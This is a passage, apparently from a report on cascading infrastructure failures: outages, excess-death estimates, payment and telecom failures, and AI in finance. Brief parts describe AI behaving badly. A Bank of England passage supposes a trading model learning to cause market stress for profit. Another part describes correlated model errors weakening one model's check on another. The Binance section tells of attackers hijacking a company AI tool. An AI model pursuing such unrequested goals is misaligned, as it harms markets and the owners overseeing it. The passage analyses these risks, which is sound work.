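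CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. That did little for machines that had already crashed, because many of them crashed again each time they started, before they could download anything. Staff had to repair them by hand, often one at a time. It took about six days to restore 97% of them and ten to restore 99%. Here *r* was over a hundred times as long as the fault.

The effect on hospitals is hard to measure. Tully and colleagues, in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (2025), scanned the networks of 2,232 American hospitals from outside and found signs of disruption at 759. CrowdStrike rejected the study's method because the researchers had not checked their findings with the hospitals. Even if the true number is half that, the outage disrupted several hundred hospitals across many states in one morning, which a power cut would not have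 done.

The outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) on 20 October 2025 spread through a different sort of product, rented computing power. The trouble was in AWS's northern Virginia region, which many companies use. According to Amazon's account, two copies of an automatic program were updating the internet address of an important database. One copy ran slowly and wrote an old version of the address over the new one. The other copy then deleted the old version during routine cleaning, which left the address blank. Engineers had to repair this because the automation could not.

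Engineers restored the address in under three hours, but other AWS services had built up such a backlog that full recovery took about 14 hours. The outage took down Snapchat, Signal, and some services of Lloyds Bank and the tax authority in Britain. Few of the bank's customers had reason to know that it relied on a data centre in Virginia.

The AWS outage resembles Christiano's correlated automation failure on a small scale, although no AI model caused it. Two automatic systems, each doing its job, interfered with each other. But engineers could still step in, and the systems had no goal that would have led them to resist.

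### Whether different AI models make the same mistakes

If every hospital in a region used the same AI model to check drug orders, one flaw could affect them all, much as one faulty CrowdStrike update disrupted many organizations at once. Using models from different companies could reduce this risk, but how much depends on whether the models' mistakes are independent.

Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had chosen at random among three wrong answers, they would have agreed a third of the time. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models also shared many errors across companies. *Great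 Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable, and raised particular concern about using one model to check another.

Suppose two models from different companies each check 100,000 drug orders, each gets 2% wrong, and the pharmacy looks only at orders on which they disagree. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 40 orders and would agree on a third of those, so 13 bad orders would get through. If half of each model's errors fell on the same orders, both would be wrong on 1,000 and would agree on 60% of those, so 600 would get through. Only the 60% figure comes from the research. One model alone would let through 2,000, so a second model still helps, but much less than the pharmacy might think.

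This evidence weakens the idea that buying from several suppliers is enough to prevent a joint failure, so a map should show two AI products as at least partly linked until someone has tested them on the same work. The evidence comes mostly from test questions, which are very different from running a pump or a hospital ward, and two models that misread the same question may not fail at the same time. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, and the research did not examine hidden goals.

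### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost almost all power. It was Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and tested nearly every link in the imaginary town. The official explanation does not involve AI, and the Spanish grid operator ruled out a cyberattack the next day.

The final report of a 49-member expert panel, published by ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, found no single cause. Voltage on the Spanish grid had risen too far, and some power stations disconnected to avoid damage. Many of them had been helping to hold the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, the part of the power that moves back and forth in a grid without doing useful work. After they disconnected, the voltage rose further and more stations disconnected.

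Several weaknesses allowed this loop to start. ENTSO-E's briefing on the findings, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), explains that Spain allowed voltages of up to 435 kilovolts on its main lines, compared with 420 in Portugal, so voltage could rise only a little further before stations disconnected. Renewable generators ran in a mode that did not respond to voltage. Staff had to manually switch on the equipment that absorbs reactive power, and at 12:32 only about 58% of its capacity was in use.

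The Iberian grid collapsed in less than half a minute. At 12:32:57 it lost 355 megawatts of generation in Granada. At 12:33:16 it lost 727 megawatts in Badajoz, and a second later another 928 across five provinces. By 12:33:21 the lines that kept Spain's grid synchronised with France's had disconnected. The whole Iberian system was down three seconds later, according to ENTSO-E's early chronology (2025). Automatic defences cut off some customers, which helps when a grid is short of power but does not lower a high voltage.

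This sequence supports the critics of the simple network model. The Spanish grid was still in one piece when the failures began, so a model that counted only connections would have shown no problem. The panel's account is incomplete, though. ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* reports that the panel never received some Spanish data, so it could not establish why certain generating units had disconnected.

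Trains, lifts and traffic lights stopped at once. *Portugal and Spain blackout and its recovery* (Beck Peccoz, 2025), written for the Spanish internet exchange ESpanix, puts the loss of mobile data at about two hours and of calls at about four. Results varied a lot between companies. The Portugal News (2025) reports that up to 90% of Digi's customers in Portugal had no coverage for more than 24 hours, while MEO, which had more batteries, did much better.

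Card payments fell by about 55%, but the payment system mostly worked. The terminals had enough battery and the central clearing system ran normally. Large shops with generators kept selling, sometimes by approving card payments offline. Payments at small shops fell by more than 80% at the worst moments. As in the imaginary town, many shops closed because their own equipment had no power.

Hospitals stayed open on generators, but *Blackout in Spain* (Castro-Delgado, Azeli and colleagues, 2025) found that many lacked stable generators and good access to fuel, and that none of Spain's ambulance services had a plan for a blackout. Patients who relied on medical equipment at home were the most vulnerable. Home oxygen machines usually have no battery, and portable ones run for two to eight hours on battery. Patients who relied on them crowded into emergency departments, and at least one person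 died when a home ventilator failed.

| Link from the power grid | What happened |
|---|---|
| To hospitals | Held, on generators |
| To water supply | Held |
| To the core of the internet | Mostly held; one large data centre lost some of its generators |
| To payment clearing | Held |
| To mobile phones | Failed within hours in many areas |
| To small shops | Mostly failed at once |
| To medical equipment at home | Failed for patients without a battery or spare oxygen |

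The internet's core kept working during the blackout. Hohlfeld reports in *When the Lights Went Out* that traffic at four large exchanges fell by 33% to 70% but never stopped. A later generator failure at one data centre disturbed global internet routing more than the blackout had.

Operators began restoring power with electricity from France and Morocco and with hydroelectric plants that can start without an outside supply. They finished restoring Portugal's transmission grid at 00:22 the next day, about 12 hours after the collapse, and Spain's at around 04:00, nearly 16 hours after it. Some Spanish customers waited until 11:00 that morning for power.

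Officials reported eight deaths, seven in Spain and one in Portugal. Fires and fumes from sources such as candles and generators caused four of them. The full toll was probably higher. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) estimates 167 excess deaths in Spain over three days, with a plausible range of 28 to 300, and no clear excess in Portugal. An earlier paper, *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025), estimated 147 for Spain, with a range that included zero. Over the full week, Konstantinoudis and Riou found no clear excess in Spain either, perhaps because some of those who died were so frail that they would have died within days anyway.

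Many of the services that kept running relied on diesel, which was running short. Petrol stations had no power for their pumps, and tankers were stuck in traffic jams because the traffic lights were out. A small data centre in Madrid drained fuel from its employees' cars and had 20 minutes' worth left when the power came back. A public water company got its tanker through only with a police escort. If the blackout had lasted several days, every hospital, water company and data centre in Spain would have needed deliveries, and the police could not have escorted them all.

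## Estimating the harm when power, water and health care fail

Spain's official toll from the Iberian blackout was seven, while the later estimate was 167 excess deaths, about 24 times as many. Official counts often run low after an outage because somebody has to connect each death to it. The connection is obvious when a candle starts a fatal fire, but if an 88-year-old woman has a heart attack two days after climbing nine flights of stairs because the lift was off, her doctor will probably record only the heart attack on the death certificate.

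Researchers get round this by counting all deaths, whatever the cause, and subtracting the number they would normally expect:

*excess deaths* = *observed deaths* − *expected death rate* × *population*.

They work out the expected rate from earlier years, allowing for factors such as season, weather and age. Konstantinoudis and Riou, for example, trained three models on deaths from 2010 to 2024, tested them on the first months of 2025, and used the best one to predict deaths in the week of the blackout. This method counts the woman on the stairs, but it doesn't separate her death from those that would have happened that week anyway. It can also miss small effects, because the number of deaths varies from day to day. Spain's excess was only 2.4% of the deaths expected over three days.

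### A day without power in New York

New York City lost power at about 4:10 p.m. on 14 August 2003, and the last areas got it back the following evening, according to the NYC Health Department's *How power outages affect health*. Anderson and Bell (2012) compared deaths during the blackout with the number predicted by a model based on data from 1987 to 2005. Accidental deaths rose by 122% and deaths from disease by 25%, for a total of about 90 excess deaths. The estimate for accidental deaths is very uncertain, ranging from 28% to 287%. Most of the 90 probably died of disease, because disease normally kills far more people than accidents do.

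Anderson and Bell also checked whether the blackout had killed only people who would have died within days anyway. In that case, deaths would have dropped below normal soon afterwards, but the risk of death stayed slightly raised for the rest of August.

People aged 65 to 74 had the largest increase. *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas* lists possible reasons, including stopped lifts and subways, slower ambulances and closed pharmacies. Many people also lost their water supply, because buildings of more than six floors needed electric pumps, as *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents* notes.

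### Months without services in Puerto Rico

Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017. From then until the end of the year, households went an average of 84 days without electricity, 68 without water and 41 without mobile phone coverage, according to *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria* (Kishore, Marqués and colleagues, 2018).

In early December 2017 the official death toll from Hurricane Maria in Puerto Rico was 64. The island's forensic institute had to confirm every disaster death, which meant taking the body to San Juan or sending a medical examiner to the town. George Washington University's *Ascertainment of the Estimated Excess Mortality from Hurricane María in Puerto Rico* drew on interviews with 26 people involved in certifying and registering deaths. It found that most doctors had no formal training in filling in death certificates. Some were reluctant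 to blame the hurricane because the judgement seemed subjective and they worried about liability. In August 2018 the governor raised the toll to 2,975 (Axios, *Hurricane Maria's official death count raised to 2,975 after study*, 2018).

The new figure came from the university's study, *Differential and persistent risk of excess mortality from Hurricane Maria* (Santos-Burgoa, Sandberg and colleagues, 2018). The researchers used registered deaths from September 2017 to February 2018. They estimated 1,191 excess deaths on the assumption that the population had followed census projections. But the population fell by about 280,000, or 8%, between September and February, and a smaller population should have fewer deaths. Allowing for this raised the estimate to 2,975, with a range of 2,658 to 3,290.

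A smaller example shows how much departures can change an estimate of excess deaths. Suppose a village of 1,000 people normally has ten deaths a year but has twelve in the year of a storm, an excess of two. If a tenth of the villagers had left before anyone died, and they were as healthy as the rest, the expected number of deaths falls to nine and the excess rises to three. The people who left Puerto Rico were mostly young, with a median age of 25, so the estimate there also had to account for age.

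Kishore and colleagues estimated deaths after the storm from a household survey rather than the death register. In early 2018, they visited 3,299 randomly chosen households and asked who had died. Among 9,522 people, they found 38 deaths between the hurricane and the end of December. This death rate was 62% above the official rate for the same period in 2016 and implied 4,645 excess deaths across the island.

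The estimate of 4,645 deaths has a range of 793 to 8,498. At the 2016 death rate, the survey would have found about 23 deaths, so the estimate rests on only about 15 additional ones. The survey also missed people who had lived alone and died, because nobody was left in their households to interview. Correcting for this and for household size raised the estimate to 5,740.

The two studies are compatible, since Santos-Burgoa and colleagues' range falls entirely within Kishore and colleagues'. The register is a better basis for the total because it doesn't depend on a small sample, but the survey is more useful for learning what people had gone without. *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria* (Cowan, Zavala and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that puts the toll at 3,000 to 3,500. That estimate leaves out deaths outside Puerto Rico. The University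 of Toronto's *New study shows higher death toll among Puerto Ricans following Hurricane Maria* reports 514 additional deaths over six months among people of Puerto Rican origin in the United States.

Families in the survey attributed about a third of all 38 deaths after the storm, or about 13, to delayed or prevented medical care, and nearly a tenth directly to the hurricane. Those 13 deaths nearly match the 15 excess deaths, so interrupted care might explain most of the excess. But that would be true only if the families were right about the cause and their relatives would otherwise have survived the year, which Kishore and colleagues had no way to check.

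### Who dies, and from what

The harm from a short outage can depend most on the weather. A winter storm in February 2021 overwhelmed the Texas power grid and left millions without reliable electricity for several days. The state eventually counted 246 deaths from the storm, and Insurance Journal (2022) breaks them down by cause.

| Cause of death in Texas | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Extreme cold | 161 |
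| Existing illness made worse, for example by missed dialysis or oxygen | 25 |
| Dangerous roads | 22 |
| Carbon monoxide | 19 |
| Fire | 10 |
| Falls and other injuries | 9 |

The storm would have caused some of these deaths even if the grid had held, especially those on icy roads. But the state probably left other deaths out of its count. The Texas Tribune (2022) reports that when the official tally was 151, BuzzFeed estimated that the real toll was four or five times as high, or roughly 600 to 750. The state probably missed more deaths from worsened illness than from any other cause, because they are hard to connect to an outage.

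Carbon monoxide, which has no smell, kills people who run a generator or a barbecue indoors during an outage to keep warm or cook. These deaths are fairly easy to attribute and to prevent, so they may get more attention than their number alone would justify.

When the power fails, people who need electrical equipment at home are in danger much sooner than their neighbours. The NYC Health Department reports that 7.6% of New York households include someone who uses such equipment, and that the share is nearly 17% in some neighbourhoods. In Puerto Rico, 9.5% of households in the survey had a problem with breathing equipment that needed electricity, and 14.4% had trouble getting medicines.

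Delayed treatment takes longer to kill people. Cowan and colleagues compared Puerto Rican death certificates from the six months or so after Hurricane Maria with those from the same months a year earlier. Deaths from cardiovascular disease rose from 2,656 to 3,023, and deaths from diabetes, kidney failure and chronic lung disease also rose. Cancer deaths fell slightly. This pattern is consistent with people going without dialysis, insulin or oxygen, since missed cancer treatment would probably take longer to affect the death rate.

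The evidence on unsafe water is much weaker. In Texas, 14 million people had to boil their water, but the state's list has no category for deaths from drinking contaminated water. Deaths from sepsis in Puerto Rico rose from 409 to 566, the largest proportional increase of any major cause. Dirty water may have contributed, but so may infected wounds and late treatment.

One study does try to separate the effects of losing water from those of losing power. Downer, Holland and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents*, followed 45,439 long-stay residents of 1,174 Texas nursing homes. Death rates were falling everywhere because of COVID-19 vaccines, but they fell less in homes that had lost power or water. The difference was 0.13 percentage points a week from the second to the fifth week after the storm. If the outages caused this difference,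 they led to about 44 extra deaths among the 8,521 residents of the affected homes. Officials would have had little reason to link deaths that late to the storm.

In homes that lost both services, the difference was 0.60 percentage points a week, more than the usual weekly death rate of about half a percent, but the range was wide, from 0.04 to 1.16. Homes that lost only power or only water had no clear increase. Perhaps staff can make up for one missing service but not two. But the homes didn't report how long their outages lasted, so losing both may simply be a sign of a longer outage.

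Losing power alone may still kill nursing home residents. *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* found that after Hurricane Irma, deaths in Florida nursing homes that lost power were roughly 25% higher within a week, and about 10% higher within 30 days, than in those that kept it. Frail people were also the main victims in Spain, where Konstantinoudis and Riou estimate that women aged 85 and over made up more than half of the excess deaths.

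### When hospitals lose their computers

A hospital can also lose its records and ordering systems while its power and water keep working. Ransomware causes this kind of failure, and attacks on health care more than doubled between 2016 and 2021, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2023).

In *Hacked to Pieces*, Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026) linked a database of cyberattacks on American hospitals to claims data from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers older people. Hospitals that criminals attack may differ from other hospitals, for example by having older computers, so they compared each attacked hospital with hospitals that were first attacked at least five weeks later.

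In the first week of a ransomware attack, the number of patients a hospital treated fell by 17% to 24%, and it recovered within three weeks, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). Among patients already in hospital when the attack began, in-hospital deaths rose by 34% to 38%. If three in every hundred of these patients would normally have died, about four died.

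Looking at patients who had already arrived was sensible, because the attack could not have affected which patients were included. Patients who arrive after an attack may be sicker than usual, since ambulances and doctors send some people elsewhere. But the figure therefore leaves out anyone who died on a longer ambulance journey or stayed at home.

These deaths are good evidence for part of Burton-White's argument, because they suggest that losing access to information can kill people even when the power stays on. Suppose 13,000 patients die in a country's hospitals in a normal week (an invented figure), and then every hospital loses its computer systems in the same week. A 36% rise in deaths would mean about 4,700 more. The real increase could be higher, because no unaffected hospital could take the patients, or lower, because younger patients might cope better than those on Medicare.

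### Scaling up from New York

New York had a little over eight million residents in 2003, so the 90 excess deaths come to about 11 per million. At the same rate, a similar outage across a country of 330 million people, roughly the size of the United States, would cause

90 ÷ 8,000,000 × 330,000,000 ≈ 3,700 deaths.

Such an outage would be terrible but far below a global catastrophe. It would take about 2,700 of them to reach Bostrom and Ćirković's threshold of 10 million deaths.

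Other events give very different rates. The Iberian figure in the table combines the estimates for Spain and Portugal, although Portugal's was only six and the true number may have been zero.

| Event | Excess deaths | Population | Deaths per million | Scaled to 330 million people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain and Portugal, less than a day | 173 | 55 million | 3 | 1,000 |
| New York, just over a day | 90 | 8 million | 11 | 3,700 |
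| Puerto Rico, weeks to months | 2,975 | 3.328 million | 894 | 295,000 |

The Iberian blackout happened in mild weather, which probably explains part of the gap with New York. Puerto Rico's rate includes deaths from wind and floods. Even at that rate, about seven million of the world's roughly eight billion people would die, which is still below the threshold.

Deaths can also be scaled by time. If the New York blackout is treated as one day, 84 days at the same rate would cause 945 deaths per million, close to the 894 in Puerto Rico. The match is partly luck, since many Puerto Rican homes still had no power in January, but it suggests that deaths may rise fairly steadily with time while supplies keep coming. Ships still brought food and fuel to the island, and people could leave for the mainland.

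At 3,700 deaths a day, a country of 330 million would lose about 1.35 million people in a year. This calculation wrongly assumes that the daily death rate would stay constant. On the first day, most people have food at home and hospitals have fuel for their generators. As these supplies run out, more people are in danger. Once water treatment stops, everyone who drinks tap water is at risk, and after weeks without food deliveries, almost everyone is.

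Suppose a city of a million people loses power, and 11 people die each day for 20 days. Food deliveries then stop, and once people run out of food, 1% of the population (an invented figure) dies each week. That is 10,000 deaths in the first week, about 130 times the earlier weekly toll. Nobody could have predicted this from the death rate in the first 20 days, but someone who counted the food in the warehouses might have.

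Scaling by days can also overestimate deaths. The frailest people tend to die first, so the death rate may then fall for a while. People also adapt: relatives take a patient to a house with a generator, neighbours share a camping stove, and hospitals transfer patients to places that still have power. Such transfers are only possible if somewhere still has power, so a regional outage is a poor guide to a national one.

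### Whether a year without power would kill most Americans

The best-known estimate for a very long outage is that 90% of Americans would die within a year. It comes from hearings about an electromagnetic pulse (EMP), a burst of energy from a nuclear weapon exploded high above the ground. A pulse could damage electronics and power equipment across much of a continent. Congress set up a commission, chaired by the physicist and engineer William Graham, to study the threat.

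At a hearing on 10 July 2008, published as the House Armed Services Committee's *Threat Posed by Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Attack* (2009), Congressman Roscoe Bartlett told Graham about *One Second After*, a novel he had read before publication. A year after an EMP attack in the novel, 90% of Americans are dead and only 25,000 people are still alive in New York City. In the hills of North Carolina, where the novel is set, 80% are dead. Bartlett asked whether this was realistic, and Graham replied, "We think that is in the correct range."

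Graham said that nobody had experience of losing the infrastructure in a country of 300 million people, most of whom do not provide their own food. But people had once lived without it. He thought that about 30 million people, or 10%, could probably survive in a basically rural economy, so the other 90% would presumably die.

This is a weak estimate of how many people the land could feed without modern infrastructure, because a country's past population was not the most it could have fed. The estimate also depends heavily on the period chosen. The United States had about 31 million people in 1860 but 50 million in 1880. Lowell Wood, another member of the commission, compared life after a year without power to the 1880s, according to The National Interest's *Millions of Americans Could Die*. If the 1880 population is used, about 17% of Graham's 300 million would survive rather than 10%. But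 few Americans now have the horses, tools or skills of 1880, so fewer could survive.

Wood was inconsistent about the number of deaths. He gave the commission's estimate as "tens of millions, perhaps a great deal more", but added that most Americans would die. Twenty million deaths would fit the first description but leave more than nine in ten Americans alive.

The commission tested control devices and about 50 vehicles, and Graham thought it had estimated that an average city has about three days' supply of food. These facts alone don't show how many people would die. To estimate that, the commission would also have needed to work out how much food was stored outside the cities, how much of it could still be moved, and how much drinking water people could get. Graham offered no such calculation at the hearing.

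Later witnesses repeated the 90% figure without mentioning the novel. In 2014 Peter Vincent Pry, who had served on the commission, told a House subcommittee that an EMP could kill 90% of the population, according to Security Magazine. The following year James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, cited the figure to the Senate's homeland security committee, according to Power Magazine's *Threats to Electric Power Grid Could Result in “Black Sky Days”*. Woolsey said there were two estimates, two-thirds and 90%, and that the commission's 2008 report dealt with the matter briefly. In the answer Power Magazine quoted, he did not explain how either number was reached. All three witnesses relied on the same commission, so they are not independent sources.

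Puerto Rico is the closest thing to a test of Graham's claim, and about 0.09% of its people died, a thousandth of the share he gave. The comparison is unfair, because he was describing a whole country without power for a year, with nobody able to send enough help. No modern country has gone through that, so studies of real outages can neither confirm his figure nor rule it out.

Even if Graham's 90% figure were 30 times too high, a year without power would still kill about 3% of Americans. That would be about ten million people, which just about reaches the threshold for a global catastrophe.

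## Estimating the harm when payments, communications and information fail

Payments, phones and the internet can fail while the power stays on. This puts far fewer people in immediate danger than a power outage does, because taps still run and hospital equipment still works. Most of the measured harm is lost income, and the clearest danger to life is that people cannot reach emergency services. This kind of loss is the closest to the one Burton-White describes.

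### How a payment settles

When somebody taps a card, the terminal sends the amount to the shop's bank or payment processor, which passes it through a card network such as Visa to the customer's bank. That bank checks the account and approves or declines the payment, usually within seconds. No money has moved between the banks yet. Later the network adds up what they owe one another, and they pay the difference, typically within a day or two. If customers of bank A spend $60 million in shops that use bank B, and customers of B spend $55 million in shops that use A, then A pays B $5 million.

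Each step can fail separately. A shop with no connection can't ask for approval, although some terminals accept small payments offline and send them later. If the customer's bank doesn't answer, the card network can sometimes approve the purchase on the bank's behalf. If settlement fails, nobody at the till notices, but the shop doesn't receive its money and may soon be unable to pay suppliers.

In a bank transfer, the sender's bank checks the request, deducts the money and sends an instruction through a payment system to the recipient's bank. The banks settle by moving money between their accounts at the central bank, either one payment at a time or in batches. A transfer can stop because the customer can't log in, or because the payment system or the central bank's system is down. On 27 February 2025 a hardware fault stopped the European Central Bank's system for large payments for most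 of the working day, so the payments arrived late.

### Outages, lost records and lost confidence

In an outage, equipment stops but the records survive. Once engineers restart it, everyone has the same balance as before, so most outages end within hours or days.

If a bank loses its records, restarting the computers doesn't help, because nobody knows who owns what. Staff would have to rebuild the balances from backups and from other banks' records of the same payments, which could take weeks. Large banks keep several copies to prevent this, but not every institution does. In September 2025 a fire at a South Korean government data centre destroyed 858 terabytes of civil servants' files that had no outside backup.

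People can lose confidence in a bank even when every computer works. On 9 March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank in California withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, after the bank announced losses on its bonds. By the next morning, when regulators closed the bank, they had asked for another $100 billion. The US government guaranteed all the deposits that weekend, and customers got their money. A credible promise to pay can therefore restore confidence within days, but confidence might not recover for years if nobody can make one.

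Payments would be lost permanently only if somebody destroyed the records and every copy of them, or left people unwilling to trust any replacement. Either would take much more than a long outage.

### Canada and Australia

On 8 July 2022, staff at Rogers, a Canadian telecommunications company, deleted a filter while cleaning up the settings on some routers. Routing data flooded the core of the network, which crashed within minutes because nobody had set a limit on how much data it would accept. More than 12 million customers lost service, according to the CRTC's *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), and the outage lasted 26 hours.

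The deletion was part of the sixth stage of a seven-stage upgrade. Rogers had rated the upgrade high-risk, but its risk-assessment algorithm changed the rating to low after the earlier stages went well, so staff didn't have to test the change in a laboratory. An AI system that behaves well for a year could get a similar exemption from testing.

Rogers's engineers also depended on the company's network. They couldn't reach the failed equipment remotely because the connection ran through the core that had crashed, and they struggled to call one another because their phones used the same network. The company had to send them SIM cards from its competitors. The engineers took about 14 hours to find the cause.

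The Rogers failure also stopped debit payments and electronic transfers on Interac, Canada's debit network (Interac, 2022). Canadians normally use Interac's services 20 million times a day, and many of them have no contract with Rogers. One analyst put the cost to the economy at C$142 million (BNN Bloomberg, 2022), which is less than C$12 for each Rogers customer.

The Optus failure in Australia was much smaller but probably deadlier. On 18 September 2025, during a network upgrade, the company closed a gateway without first diverting the calls that used it. Over almost 14 hours, 455 of 605 emergency calls failed to connect. James's *Early warnings not heeded in deadly triple-zero outage* reports that five people told an Optus call centre about the problem, which didn't pass on their warnings. Optus and its contractor Nokia took 13 hours to understand what was wrong, after which the repair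 took minutes.

A phone that can't reach its own network should switch to another company's for an emergency call, but only 66 callers got through this way. The switch could take 40 to 60 seconds, during which callers heard nothing. Kerry Schott, who reviewed the failure for Optus, thought people in an emergency were unlikely to wait that long.

Early reports linked four deaths to Optus's Triple Zero outage. Police later told Optus that only two were linked, according to Information Age's *Optus staff may face termination over fatal Triple Zero outage*. Even a linked death may not have been preventable, since some callers would have died with an ambulance on its way. The Australian regulator ACMA has taken Optus to court over 1,005 alleged breaches (ACMA, 2026). At up to A$250,000 each, the penalties could reach about A$251 million.

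### Tonga and Iran

Burton-White thought that a few weeks without the internet would do significant harm. Tonga, a Pacific country of about 105,000 people, had a similar outage after a volcanic eruption broke its only international cable in January 2022. Tomé (2022) reports in *Internet is back in Tonga after 38 days of outage* that traffic on the main island returned to normal once a ship had replaced 92 kilometres of cable. Some outer islands waited many more months for service to return.

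*Loss of Tonga's telecommunication* (Schia, Gjesvik and Rødningen, 2022) reports that satellites met at most 12.5% of the country's needs. For the first few days, the outside world learned about the damage mainly from Australian and New Zealand military aircraft. Tonga had agreed to buy backup service from a satellite company after an earlier break in 2019, but the two sides disagreed over money and never completed the deal.

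Money was a problem too, because many Tongans live on what relatives abroad send them over the internet. Schia and colleagues put these remittances at roughly 40% of GDP. If all of them had stopped for 38 days, the delayed sum would have been

40% × 38 ÷ 365 ≈ 4% of a year's GDP.

The actual figure was probably lower, since some connections remained and relatives could send more later. It is also hard to separate the harm done by the broken cable from that done by the eruption and the tsunami. Tongan society did not break down, but neighbouring countries helped a great deal, and a city where people order their food by phone might have coped less well.

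The government of Iran, a far larger country, deliberately cut off internet access. It had already restricted access in January 2026, and it imposed a near-total shutdown on 28 February, at the start of the war with the United States and Israel. The monitoring group NetBlocks called it the longest nationwide shutdown in modern history, according to UPI's *Iran's Internet restored for some after 88 days of blackout*. Access returned only partially, with traffic on 27 May at just 40% of its earlier level, according to Cloudflare's *Natural disasters and government interference* (2026).

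A member of Iran's Chamber of Commerce estimated that the shutdown directly cost $30 million to $40 million a day, with indirect losses probably twice as large, according to OPB's *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026). Over 88 days, the direct cost would be about $2.6 billion to $3.5 billion, and the total $8 billion to $11 billion. An economist told DW that online businesses had lost between 50% and 90% of their revenue. The communications minister said about 10 million people had jobs that depended on the internet, while other estimates were 5 million. These figures are rough because bombing, inflation and a blockade of Iran's ports were damaging the economy at the same time.

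Ynet reports that Iranians could still use a national network with local messaging and banking during the shutdown. The shutdown is therefore much better evidence about losing contact with the outside world than about losing payments. Like China's government with its firewall, Iran's government wanted shops and banks to stay open while it blocked the internet.

| Event | Duration | Who lost service | Estimated harm |
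|---|---|---|---|
| Rogers, 2022 | 26 hours | Over 12 million customers, and users of Interac | C$142 million |
| Optus, 2025 | Almost 14 hours | People who made 455 failed emergency calls | Two linked deaths |
| Tonga, 2022 | 38 days, and longer on outer islands | About 105,000 people | Delayed remittances of at most 4% of annual GDP |
| Iran, 2026 | 88 days | Most of the country | $8 billion to $11 billion, including indirect losses |

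### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). According to Binance's investigation, which Futurism reported in November, the hackers prepared for months, including by holding sham job interviews and hijacking an AI tool.

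The thieves hijacked an AI tool that belonged to Binance. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argues that Binance's ownership of the tool was the only new element of the theft, and that the other steps needed no AI. The tool served the thieves' goals, not its own, so the case is evidence about security but provides little evidence about misalignment. It suggests that a company can create a new way in for attackers when it gives an AI tool access to its systems.

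Card payments and bank transfers don't pass through Binance, so the theft could have spread to them only indirectly, for example if banks had lent heavily to firms that lost money. As of early December, there was no well-documented case of a bank or payment network failing because of it. The theft of $6.3 billion is a terrible loss for whoever has to cover it, but the transfer of money alone didn't reduce output by forcing factories or shops to close.

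### Whether AI could speed up a financial crisis

Automated trading caused a brief panic well before modern AI. On 6 May 2010, an American fund manager used a program to sell $4.1 billion of futures contracts, which are bets on the future level of share prices. The program set its pace at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Fast trading programs bought some of the contracts, then traded them rapidly among themselves. That raised the volume, so the first program sold faster. The Dow Jones index of American shares fell by nearly 1,000 points before it began to recover.

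The recovery started after an automatic safeguard paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. Buyers returned, and within about half an hour of the sale starting, most shares were back near their earlier prices. US regulators describe the sequence in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. The crash reversed quickly because nothing had happened to the companies themselves. The records were also intact, so the exchanges could cancel more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. If banks have actually lost money, a pause gives people time to think but doesn't replace what was lost.

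The economists Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann consider that harder case in *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Crises* (2024). In a crisis, a bank tries to survive rather than make a profit, and has to decide whether to keep lending or pull its money out. It does best to keep lending if the others will, and to pull out before them if they won't. AI could make this decision much faster than people, so a crisis that once took days or weeks might take minutes or hours. AI might also decide to keep lending, and so prevent a panic. Danielsson and Uthemann therefore expect AI to make markets calmer most of the time but crises worse.

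The speed of a bank run matters because the central bank needs time to arrange a loan. Suppose a bank can pay out 20% of its deposits (an invented figure) before it runs out of cash. If customers withdraw 1% of deposits an hour, the central bank has 20 hours, but it has only 20 minutes if their AI assistants withdraw 1% a minute.

A separate worry is that many banks will use similar models. If those models underestimate the same risk, the banks will buy the same assets and later try to sell them at the same time. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), written for the European Systemic Risk Board, lists similar models among the features of AI that could spread trouble through the financial system, along with speed, a small number of suppliers and too much trust in the output. The Financial Stability Board, which advises the largest economies,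 also points to reliance on a few suppliers. Its *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) says authorities are still at an early stage of tracking this reliance.

In *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee suggests that a trading model might learn that it makes more money when markets are under stress, and then act to make stress more likely. This would be misalignment, because the model would have found a profitable strategy that its owners had not asked for and had failed to rule out.

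One experiment provides evidence against the fear that AI traders would all panic together. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) gave language models a trading task that researchers had used to study herding in people. The models followed the crowd less than people did and relied more on their own information. However, they could still be led to herd when explicitly told to maximise profit, an instruction a bank would probably give them. A laboratory task with a few choices is also very different from a market in which a firm might go bankrupt within a day.

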